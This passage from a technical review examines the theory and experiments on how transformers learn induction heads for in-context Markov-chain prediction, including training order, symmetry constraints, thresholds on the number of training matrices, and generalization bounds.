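where ḡ_i is the average signal at position i, weighted by attention. The rate for a first-layer score contains an extra factor of β, so it is far slower at the start. Take the two-symbol prior with repeat probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and sequences of 1,000 tokens. Ignoring sampling error, β would reach about 1 before any parent's score had risen by even 0.02. The second layer would therefore learn to match while the first layer was still storing averages of everything so far.

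Training all the layers together may well give the same end result as training them one at a time. In their single-parent experiments, Nichani and colleagues started both attention layers and the read-out at zero and trained them together. Attention has no effect on the output when the read-out is zero, so the read-out had to change first. The trained model's first layer still encoded the parents.

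One of their experiments shows how joint training can end elsewhere. They trained a more standard two-layer transformer, with feed-forward networks and random embeddings, on a random graph. The positions without a parent seemed to attend to the first token, whereas in the proof they attend evenly to everything so far. In the reduced model this difference would matter. Suppose half the positions are roots, there are ten equally common symbols, and every root stores the first token. Whenever the current token happens to equal the first token, all the roots match it. Only 9% of the matching positions then hold real evidence about the transition, and increasing β doesn't help. This would happen in about one sequence in ten, too often for a guarantee that holds with probability 0.99. (The larger transformer may avoid the problem, because its second layer can also learn to ignore certain positions.)

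### Fixing weights in advance

The reduced model of Nichani and colleagues copies the pattern they saw in a trained full model, where only three blocks became large. The other entries were small but not exactly zero, and they can matter on new chains. For example, the full model's read-out can mix a fixed table of transition probabilities into the prediction. Counts from a short sequence are noisy, so training can lower the loss by using the table to pull them toward the average of the prior. Suppose the table gets 5% of the weight and gives each of two symbols a probability of 0.5. On a new chain where the true probability is 0.95, the prediction approaches 0.9275, and a longer sequence does not correct it. The reduced model can't make this error because its read-out is fixed.

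The first layer in Wang and colleagues' model has even less freedom, because its only trainable number is a slope, p. A token z places back gets a score of −p(z − 1), and a position cannot attend to itself. Any positive p gives the previous token the highest score, and p starts positive. Their Lemma 4.3 shows that p grows without limit. The previous token gets at least 1 − e^(−p) of the attention however long the sequence is, so this layer avoids the dilution that affects first layers with one score per distance. ALiBi uses the same linear penalty, but the ALiBi heads in Han and colleagues' model could not peak at the previous token. This layer can, because excluding the position itself makes the previous token the nearest one.

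Once p is infinite, training the remaining parameters has a single fixed point, where they equal the target's. The limiting model therefore agrees with the target on new inputs as well as familiar ones. Wang and colleagues do not state this as a theorem about new data. This kind of transfer is also easier than estimating a new transition matrix, because the target is one fixed function with a known sharpness and learning its parameters is enough.

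In *What One Cannot, Two Can*, the assumption about the feed-forward network leaves out little of what training has to learn for ordinary Markov chains. The network only has to pass on the current token, which a skip connection does even when the first layer is still wrong. With longer histories, the network has to recover the oldest token from the first layer's weighted average, and can do that only if the average is already right. The same assumption would then leave out part of what training has to learn. The paper notes that one can view its fixed weights as a form of good initialisation.

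Kawata and colleagues fix the whole first layer by placing the previous token in the embedding. They also train each matrix with a single step, which lets them read the strength of each link directly from a gradient. In their three-layer experiment, they trained all the weights together and varied spacings still favoured matching by content. The trend therefore does not depend on these simplifications, although the exact threshold might.

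### Giving each head its own lag

With several parents, the first layer needs several heads. If two heads start with identical scores and the next layer uses them in the same way, they get identical gradients at every step and stay identical. Nichani and colleagues named this symmetry as the obstacle to extending their proof. In their experiments with two or three parents, they initialized the attention weights randomly with a standard deviation of 0.01, and each head learned a different parent.

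Chen and colleagues remove the problem by assigning each head a lag at the start. The predictions don't depend on which head copies which lag, on new chains or old ones, but every parent needs a head. If two heads settled on lag 1 and none on lag 2, the second layer would have no copy of the lag-2 parent to match, and its predictions would be wrong on any chain where that parent matters. The assignment rules out this failure, which could happen from a random start.

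### Restrictions that follow from symmetry

The reduced models assume that most weights stay at fixed values. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves a restriction of this kind for a model in which every weight is trainable. Each sequence is a list of labeled items followed by a repeat of one item, and the model has to give that item's label. The items, labels and position codes are vectors of D numbers. The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer, with 28D² weights in total (114,688 for D = 64).

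If all weights start at zero and follow the gradient of the population loss, they never leave a space of 19 dimensions. The proof requires the data distribution to stay the same under any rotation that acts on all the items and labels together, and under any rotation of all the position codes. These rotations then leave the average gradient unchanged too, so each block of a weight matrix must be zero, a multiple of the identity, or (for positions) a combination of the identity and a fixed matrix M that links each label's position code to its item's. The 19 dimensions correspond to three numbers for the first layer, 12 for the second and four for the output. One of these numbers, β_2, sets how strongly the query matches stored items. It applies equally to all items, so symmetry produces the shared matching rule that Chen and colleagues build into their model.

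The 19-dimensional theorem proves that training stays in this space, but not that it converges to an induction head. In the experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large: one makes each label attend to its item, another (β_2) makes the query find the matching label, and the third copies that label to the output. Training with only these three gave nearly the same curves, slightly faster. For this smaller model, the paper proves that the three numbers emerge in a fixed order and that the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the context length. Both results describe training on one distribution, and neither bounds the error on data from another source.

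A follow-up, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), extends the idea to any number of layers and heads. Musat and colleagues object that most theoretical work trains one component at a time while freezing the rest. In their tasks, the model has to predict the next token from short blocks of tokens, each at a random position. The tasks include induction with longer histories and chains of several lookups. Relabelling the tokens consistently gives another valid sequence, unless it breaks up pairs of tokens that always belong together.

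They prove that the weights can stay within an invariant manifold, a set that gradient descent never leaves once it starts there. Each coordinate on the manifold describes one elementary operation, such as attending to the previous position or matching a token against a stored copy. For two layers with one head each and blocks of two tokens, their construction has 28 coordinates. Removing the coordinates for memorised pairs leaves 19 (3 + 12 + 4), the same number as in the earlier paper.

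The theorem covers only training that starts on the manifold. Musat and colleagues show by experiment, but do not prove, that training moves toward it from elsewhere. The manifold contains both solutions that rely on memorised pairs and solutions that read the context, so a model on it may or may not transfer. When several circuits that read the context could solve a task, the random starting weights determined which one the model learned, with sharp boundaries between the regions of starting values. The paper proves no general theorem about convergence or OOD data. It notes that a model relying only on relations between tokens is the kind that handles unseen tokens, but offers this as a motivation for studying the symmetry and does not derive a bound on error.

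### Which layer learns first

The proofs differ in which layer learns first. Nichani and colleagues train the first layer before the second, as does *What One Cannot, Two Can*. In the analyses by Bietti and colleagues and by Edelman and colleagues, the second layer learns first.

Starting every weight at zero also favours this second order. In the three-number version of the induction head, the matching strength β_2 affects the prediction only if the output weight is non-zero, and the first layer affects it only if the output weight and β_2 are both non-zero. The output weight therefore has to move first, then β_2, then the first layer. The proofs that train the first layer early replace the first two steps with a built-in identity read-out and a built-in weak preference for matches.

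Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, show that the order can determine whether training succeeds. Their one-layer model has to tell whether a word contains a certain symbol, and it has to learn from labelled words which symbol that is. It learns an attention score and an output weight for each symbol. Training words can have any length, though long ones are rare.

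Taking one gradient step on the attention scores and then training only the output weights provably fails, however long that training lasts. Whatever the initial output weights, the loss for at least one symbol stays above a fixed positive level. If the output weights are equal, for example, shifting attention between symbols doesn't change the output, so the attention scores have no gradient. Training works with one step on the output weights, then one on the attention scores, then further training of the output weights. When both parts train together, the output weights also separate the right symbol first.

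This result is consistent with the proofs that start with attention, but it shows how much their fixed read-out contributes. The correct output weights in this task depend on the unknown symbol, whereas in those proofs an identity read-out is correct for every transition matrix. Setting the attention in advance is an alternative, but it requires many heads. With an alphabet of d symbols, d heads with one symbol each are enough, but a small multiple of √d heads is not, as long as the output weights stay below a certain size.

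The theorem covers words of unlimited length but doesn't guarantee correct answers on long ones, because long words count for little in the average loss. For example, with an alphabet of ten symbols, an attention score that gives the right symbol 4,000 times the weight of any other is enough to bring the average loss below 0.1. But if the right symbol appears only once in a word of 40,000 symbols, it gets just 9% of the attention, and the model gives the wrong answer.

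Wang and colleagues compare the speeds of two heads that train together in the second layer. The head that copies by position learns at a steady rate from the start. The induction head's matching weight w grows at a rate proportional to w itself, so it takes off slowly from a small starting value σ. This causes a plateau whose length is of order

(1 + α)² · L · log(1/σ) / w*²,

where L is the sequence length, w* is the target's matching weight, and α is the weight of the positional output relative to the induction output. Doubling L doubles the plateau. Going from α = 1 to α = 3 makes it four times as long.

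This plateau is hard to detect from the overall loss. When α = 1, the induction output's share of the initial loss is of order 1/L. In the example with L = 40, the loss could fall by roughly 97% before the induction head starts to form. If training stopped there, the model would look almost fully trained but would still be unable to use new pairs from the context.

In this model, learning the position rule first does not prevent the induction head from learning later, because the two heads contribute to separate outputs and the induction head's error remains until that head learns. In the copying task of Kawata and colleagues, however, both rules produce the same output, so if the position rule drives the training loss to zero first, no error is left to train the other rule. The proof by Wang and colleagues therefore does not show that an induction head will eventually replace a shortcut.

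### Do the stages arise by themselves?

Chen and colleagues write that they use three stages "primarily … for analytical convenience". They expect the same sequence to appear when everything trains at once, because the stages have very different speeds. The feature weights converge exponentially, the heads polynomially and β only logarithmically.

But whether the features settle before β grows also depends on the starting values. At the beginning of joint training, the logarithm of c_P², the squared weight of feature set P, changes at a rate of 4β/C times the difference between that set's information and the weighted average over all sets, where C is the sum of the squared feature weights. β grows at a rate equal to that average, so the factor 4β/C largely determines which moves first. In the staged experiment, β and all seven feature weights started at 0.01, so C was 0.0007 and the factor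 was 57. The features could therefore settle long before β had grown much. If the feature weights had started at 1, with β still at 0.01, the factor would have been 0.006 and β would have moved first.

Chen and colleagues used a fuller model for the joint run, adding matrices that let the first layer compare tokens, another matrix that transforms what the layer copies, and standard layer normalisation. The data were the same as in the staged experiment, with three symbols and parents at lags 1 and 2. Each head still started with most of its attention on its own lag, but the share was about 57% instead of 91%.

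The results partly matched the theory. The token-comparison matrices stayed near zero and the copying matrix approached a multiple of the identity, which supports fixing them in the reduced model. The heads for lags 1 and 2 sharpened, and β rose quickly and then more slowly. But the features did not follow the predicted path. The wrong set, {2, 3}, dominated early, before the true set, {1, 2}, overtook it and the loss dropped sharply. The true set ended with about 0.6 of the weight instead of nearly 1, and two other sets kept about 0.2 each.

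This run is evidence against cleanly separated stages. The feature weights settled on one set, then switched to another after other parts of the model had changed. A likely reason the first set was wrong is that the heads were still storing mixtures of tokens, which the theorem's strong head start prevents. Under layerwise training, the model would have kept the first set, because the feature weights freeze before the heads start to learn.

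A share of 0.6 can still give good predictions on new chains. Suppose the two remaining sets are {1, 3} and {2, 3}, all histories are equally common and copying is exact. With e^β = 100, positions that agree on both true parents get 81% of the attention, compared with 93% if {1, 2} had all the weight. As β grows, the attention moves to positions that agree on all three lags. These positions still agree on both parents, so the estimate converges to the right probabilities, but it uses a third as many examples.

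Stopping while {2, 3} dominated would be much worse, because the circuit would then largely ignore the parent at lag 1. Joint training escaped from this state in this run, but the heads still had their lags assigned in advance, and a single run doesn't show how often training would escape without that assignment.

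## What changes when the training data are finite?

With finite data, a transformer can learn to recall the transition matrices it saw in training instead of estimating new ones from the context. Most analyses with population loss avoid this problem by giving every training sequence a new matrix. They also avoid the milder problem of noisy gradients computed from a limited number of sequences. Training on more sequences reduces the noise but doesn't prevent recall if they all come from the same few matrices.

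### Few sequences or few matrices

Suppose the training data consist of N sequences generated from K different transition matrices. (K was the number of triggers in the previous section.) Experiments usually fix K and draw new sequences at every step, so N is practically unlimited. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) describes training of this kind, in which the model never sees the same sequence twice and only the set of matrices is finite.

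As N grows with K fixed, the training loss approaches a population loss for a prior that contains only those K matrices. The best predictor under that prior averages the matrices' predictions, weighting each by the matrix's probability given the context. More sequences therefore make recall a better solution to the training problem.

Recall has the lower training loss because it takes less data to identify a known matrix than to estimate an unknown one. After n transitions, the loss from counting pairs is about S(S − 1)/(2n) higher than the loss from knowing the matrix, which is a difference of 0.09 for ten symbols and 500 transitions. If the K matrices have uniformly random rows, each transition gives on average 0.9 nats of evidence for the right matrix over a wrong one. Picking one matrix out of 1,000 takes about ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, or eight transitions, and picking one out of a million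 takes twice as many. So for any realistic K, a model that estimates from context does so because it lacks the capacity for recall or hasn't learned it yet.

### Two matrices and one in between

The two-symbol prior has K = 2, and a model that recalls matrices behaves like the Bayesian in the earlier example, who settles on one of the two even when the test chain follows neither. If the test chain repeats with probability 0.6, the odds in favour of the first matrix are typically about a trillion to one after 100 transitions. The model then predicts a repeat with probability 0.8, and its excess loss is 0.105. The excess loss would be only 0.020 for always predicting 0.5 and about 0.010 for counting pairs. On the training chains, recall lowers the loss by only about 0.010 at this length, much less than it adds on the new chain.

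If the test chain repeats with probability 0.5, neither matrix fits better than the other. The odds between them then drift at random, and after 100 transitions they typically favor one matrix by about a million to one. The model is therefore confident in a wrong matrix, and a longer context usually makes it more confident.

The transfer theorem of Nichani and colleagues still holds for this prior, because their reduced model has no weights that could store the two matrices. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a full transformer trained on the same data would recall them.

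Gibson and colleagues found that the circuit transformers use for recall depends on feed-forward networks, which the reduced model lacks. The first attention layer and the first feed-forward network turn each pair of neighbouring tokens into a vector. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second feed-forward network combines the average with the current token to produce the stored probabilities. When Gibson and colleagues inserted the average from a sequence generated by one matrix into a sequence generated by another, the model predicted according to the first matrix. The first feed-forward network has to be nonlinear, because an average of linear codes for pairs would contain only the token frequencies.

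### How many matrices are enough?

Four experiments trained transformers on fixed sets of matrices and tested them on newly drawn ones.

| Experiment | States | Training matrices | Result on new matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* | 10 | 4 to 2,048 | Error drops sharply at about 64 matrices (after 839 steps) |
| Gibson and colleagues | 10 | Varied | Induction head forms above about 94, and is expected to last above about 7,000 |
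| Lepage and colleagues | 30 | 1 to 10,000 | Success requires many matrices and a width above 32 |
| Aswadi and colleagues | 10 | 4 to 2,048 | Recall at 4 matrices, with a shift toward estimation as the number grows |

Gibson and colleagues explain their lower threshold by which of two circuits develops first. The induction head's formation time hardly depends on K, but recall takes longer to learn when there are more matrices to store. Below about 94 matrices, recall develops first and the head never forms. At K = 94, they trained 64 models that differed only in their random seeds. Some formed the head early, and others had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

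Two experiments tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit was learned. Slowing the growth of previous-token attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the second feed-forward network the identity of the matrix in use made recall easier to learn and raised the threshold about tenfold. The threshold of 94 therefore depends on the model and the training procedure as well as on the data.

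Above that threshold, the head forms, but the models can later switch to recall. The time until the switch was roughly proportional to 1/(7,000 − K)², so it would take about 25 times as long with 6,300 matrices as with 3,500. By extrapolation, models trained on more than about 7,000 matrices would never switch. A separate extrapolation, from the share of matrices the models memorised, put that limit at about 5,000.

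This upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified model of the recall circuit, the threshold rose roughly exponentially with the dimension of the averaged vector, up to the 100 dimensions needed to hold a full ten-state matrix. Removing one hidden layer from the second network lowered the threshold by a factor of ten. A larger transformer might therefore need many more matrices for the induction head to be permanent.

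*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* describes a run that falls between the two thresholds. With 128 matrices and sequences of 512 tokens, the errors on old and new matrices both fell after about 600 steps, when the induction head formed. The error on new matrices then rose again, while the error on old ones didn't. Testing at a single point in training can therefore be misleading about whether K is large enough.

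Success on new matrices also doesn't prove that the model has an induction head. In the simplified recall model, with many training matrices and a large enough averaged vector, the circuit stopped looking up stored matrices and read the transition statistics from that vector instead. It then predicted new chains nearly as well as the best estimator.

### What the model believes about the matrix

Most of these experiments compare next-token predictions, which can be the same for two models that imply different distributions over the transition matrix. Aswadi and colleagues instead let the trained model continue an eight-token prompt for 400 tokens and estimated a transition matrix from the whole sequence. They repeated this 128 times per prompt and compared the resulting matrices with two Bayesian posteriors. One had a prior limited to the training matrices, and the other used the Dirichlet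 distribution that had produced them as its prior.

With four training matrices, the estimates matched the first Bayesian. With eight, they moved toward the second Bayesian early in training and toward the first later. Eight is far fewer than the 94 matrices that Gibson and colleagues found necessary for an induction head, but the early phase may not have involved one. All of their models began by learning symbol frequencies, which also work on new chains. The two studies' training setups also differed, and Aswadi and colleagues used only one random seed. They point out that the method's validity depends on conditions they could not verify for trained transformers.

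### Relabelling and the choice of prior

A single matrix can supply many training matrices. Lepage and colleagues used one 30-state matrix and relabelled its states at random for each sequence. There are 30!, or about 3 × 10^32, possible relabellings, so the model could not rely on a fixed table. It predicted about as well on new matrices as a model trained on five million sequences, each from a fresh matrix.

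Random relabelling can make a single transition matrix satisfy the conditions of the convergence theorem of Nichani and colleagues. It makes the prior symmetric, and if the diagonal entries of the original matrix add up to 1, it also gives every transition probability a mean of 1/S. The matrix must also meet the probability floor, and its rows must differ enough.

Even with a large K, a full transformer still depends on its training prior. Lepage and colleagues trained models on matrices from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1, which tends to give each state a few likely successors. Models with ordinary learned token vectors did well near that value, but their error increased significantly when the test chains had more even probabilities. Drawing new random token vectors for every sequence made the models slightly worse near the training value but much more robust away from it. These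 models also worked on chains with more than twice as many states as in training, although they needed four layers instead of two.

Gibson and colleagues measured their thresholds rather than deriving them from theory. For in-context linear regression, where each task is a vector of coefficients, *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) places a theoretical threshold at κ = 1 and finds that it doesn't depend on the test distribution. Here κ is the number of training tasks divided by their dimension. A formula like this can't carry over directly to Markov chains if the threshold there depends on how fast two circuits learn.

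### Gradient descent on a finite number of sequences

Kawata and colleagues extend their theorem about positional shortcuts to finite samples. The same transition, governed by the max-sum ratio, occurs with high probability if each of the two gradient steps uses enough new sequences. The proof shows that the average gradient over the sample is then close to the population gradient. For S symbols, n triggers and m equally likely spacings ℓ, the sufficient numbers of sequences are, up to constants and powers of log S,

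value matrix: m · S⁵ / (n² · E[1/ℓ]²)

key-query matrix: m · S³ / n².

In the experiment with 16 symbols, two triggers and spacings from 3 to 8, these expressions come to about 38 million and 6,000. Training on only 8,192 sequences was enough for the content links to dominate, so the first requirement is probably much stricter than necessary.

The formulas also imply that spacings of 20 to 24 require about eight times as many sequences for the value matrix as spacings of 4 to 10, even though the max-sum ratio is about the same. The theorem covers only one step per matrix, so it doesn't apply when a model trains on the same sequences many times and starts to memorise them.

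*Learning and Transferring Sparse Contextual Bigrams with Linear Transformers* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2024) follows gradient-based training to convergence, but on a different task. The last token determines a small set of at most Q earlier positions, and the model has to pick out the tokens there and apply a transition matrix that is the same in every sequence. Training a one-layer transformer without softmax recovers both the positions and the matrix. Because the matrix is stored in the weights, the trained model, unlike an induction head, would make wrong predictions on sequences with a new transition matrix.

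The first stage of training needs most of the data. Attention is uniform at first, so the correct positions provide a signal of only order 1/T, where T is the sequence length, while the sampling noise doesn't shrink with T. The number of sequences needed in this stage therefore grows polynomially with T. Once the signal is well above the noise, the number needed for the rest of training is polynomial in S, Q and 1/ε, where ε is the target error, but only polylogarithmic in T. Ren and colleagues conjecture that no efficient method avoids the data-intensive first stage. Induction-head training also starts with uniform attention and a weak signal, so a finite-sample version of the induction-head proofs might require a similarly large amount of data early in training.

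The algorithm modifies ordinary gradient descent by rescaling the gradients using the known symbol frequencies and setting small attention weights to zero. In an experiment with three symbols, two relevant positions and sequences of 5,000 tokens, it came close to the true solution with 64 new sequences per step, while plain stochastic gradient descent was either too noisy or too slow. The theorem itself requires T to be at least (SQ)^10, which is about 60 million here.

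Ren and colleagues also prove a transfer result. If the model starts from a matrix learned on another task, it can skip the first stage of training and learn the new task from fewer sequences, provided that matrix is positively correlated with the new one and has the same long-run symbol frequencies. The result doesn't apply if one matrix makes repeats more likely and the other makes switches more likely, as in the two-symbol prior, because the correlation is then negative. The model must still train on the new task, whereas the transfer theorem for induction heads applies to a new matrix without any further training.

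### Bounds for any model that fits the data

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how many training strings a transformer needs and how long they should be. One of their bounds covers every transformer of a given size that fits the training strings perfectly, and another covers one drawn at random from all those that fit. The second bound requires fewer strings when a small transformer could solve the task. The paper doesn't analyse gradient descent. The transformers have limited numerical precision and no positional encodings.

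The proof represents the comparison between the trained model and the correct one as a machine that reads a string symbol by symbol. The machine can never return to a state it has left, so there is a limit C on how many times it can change state. If two models agree on every string of up to C symbols, they agree on all strings. For N random strings of up to L symbols from an alphabet of size S, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

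constant / (N · a), where a is the probability of at least C successes in L trials with success probability 1/S.

The constant depends on the size of the models and on the required confidence. If S = 2 and C = 10, then a is about 0.001 for L = 10 and 0.59 for L = 20. Doubling the length from 10 to 20 therefore reduces the required number of strings by a factor of about 600. Lengths above 20 help little more, because a can't exceed 1. The theorem gives no guarantee for lengths below C, however many strings there are. Henry and colleagues note that the constants are too large for realistic numerical predictions.

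An induction head also needs a way to find the previous token. Henry and colleagues provide one by restricting some heads to a window of nearby tokens, but this restriction makes the bound much weaker. With five symbols, two layers and a window of one token, the success probability in the formula falls from 1/5 to 1/125, and C increases.

They also trained transformers with Adam, a standard form of gradient descent, to list which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the string. They kept only the runs that fit the training data perfectly and tested them on strings five times as long. For the same total number of training tokens, fewer, longer strings often gave better results, as the theory predicts.

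These bounds apply to longer strings from a similar source, but not to new transition matrices. If the training strings came from only a few matrices, a model could fit them by memorizing those matrices and still fail on new ones, so a guarantee for every model that fits the training strings could not extend to new matrices.
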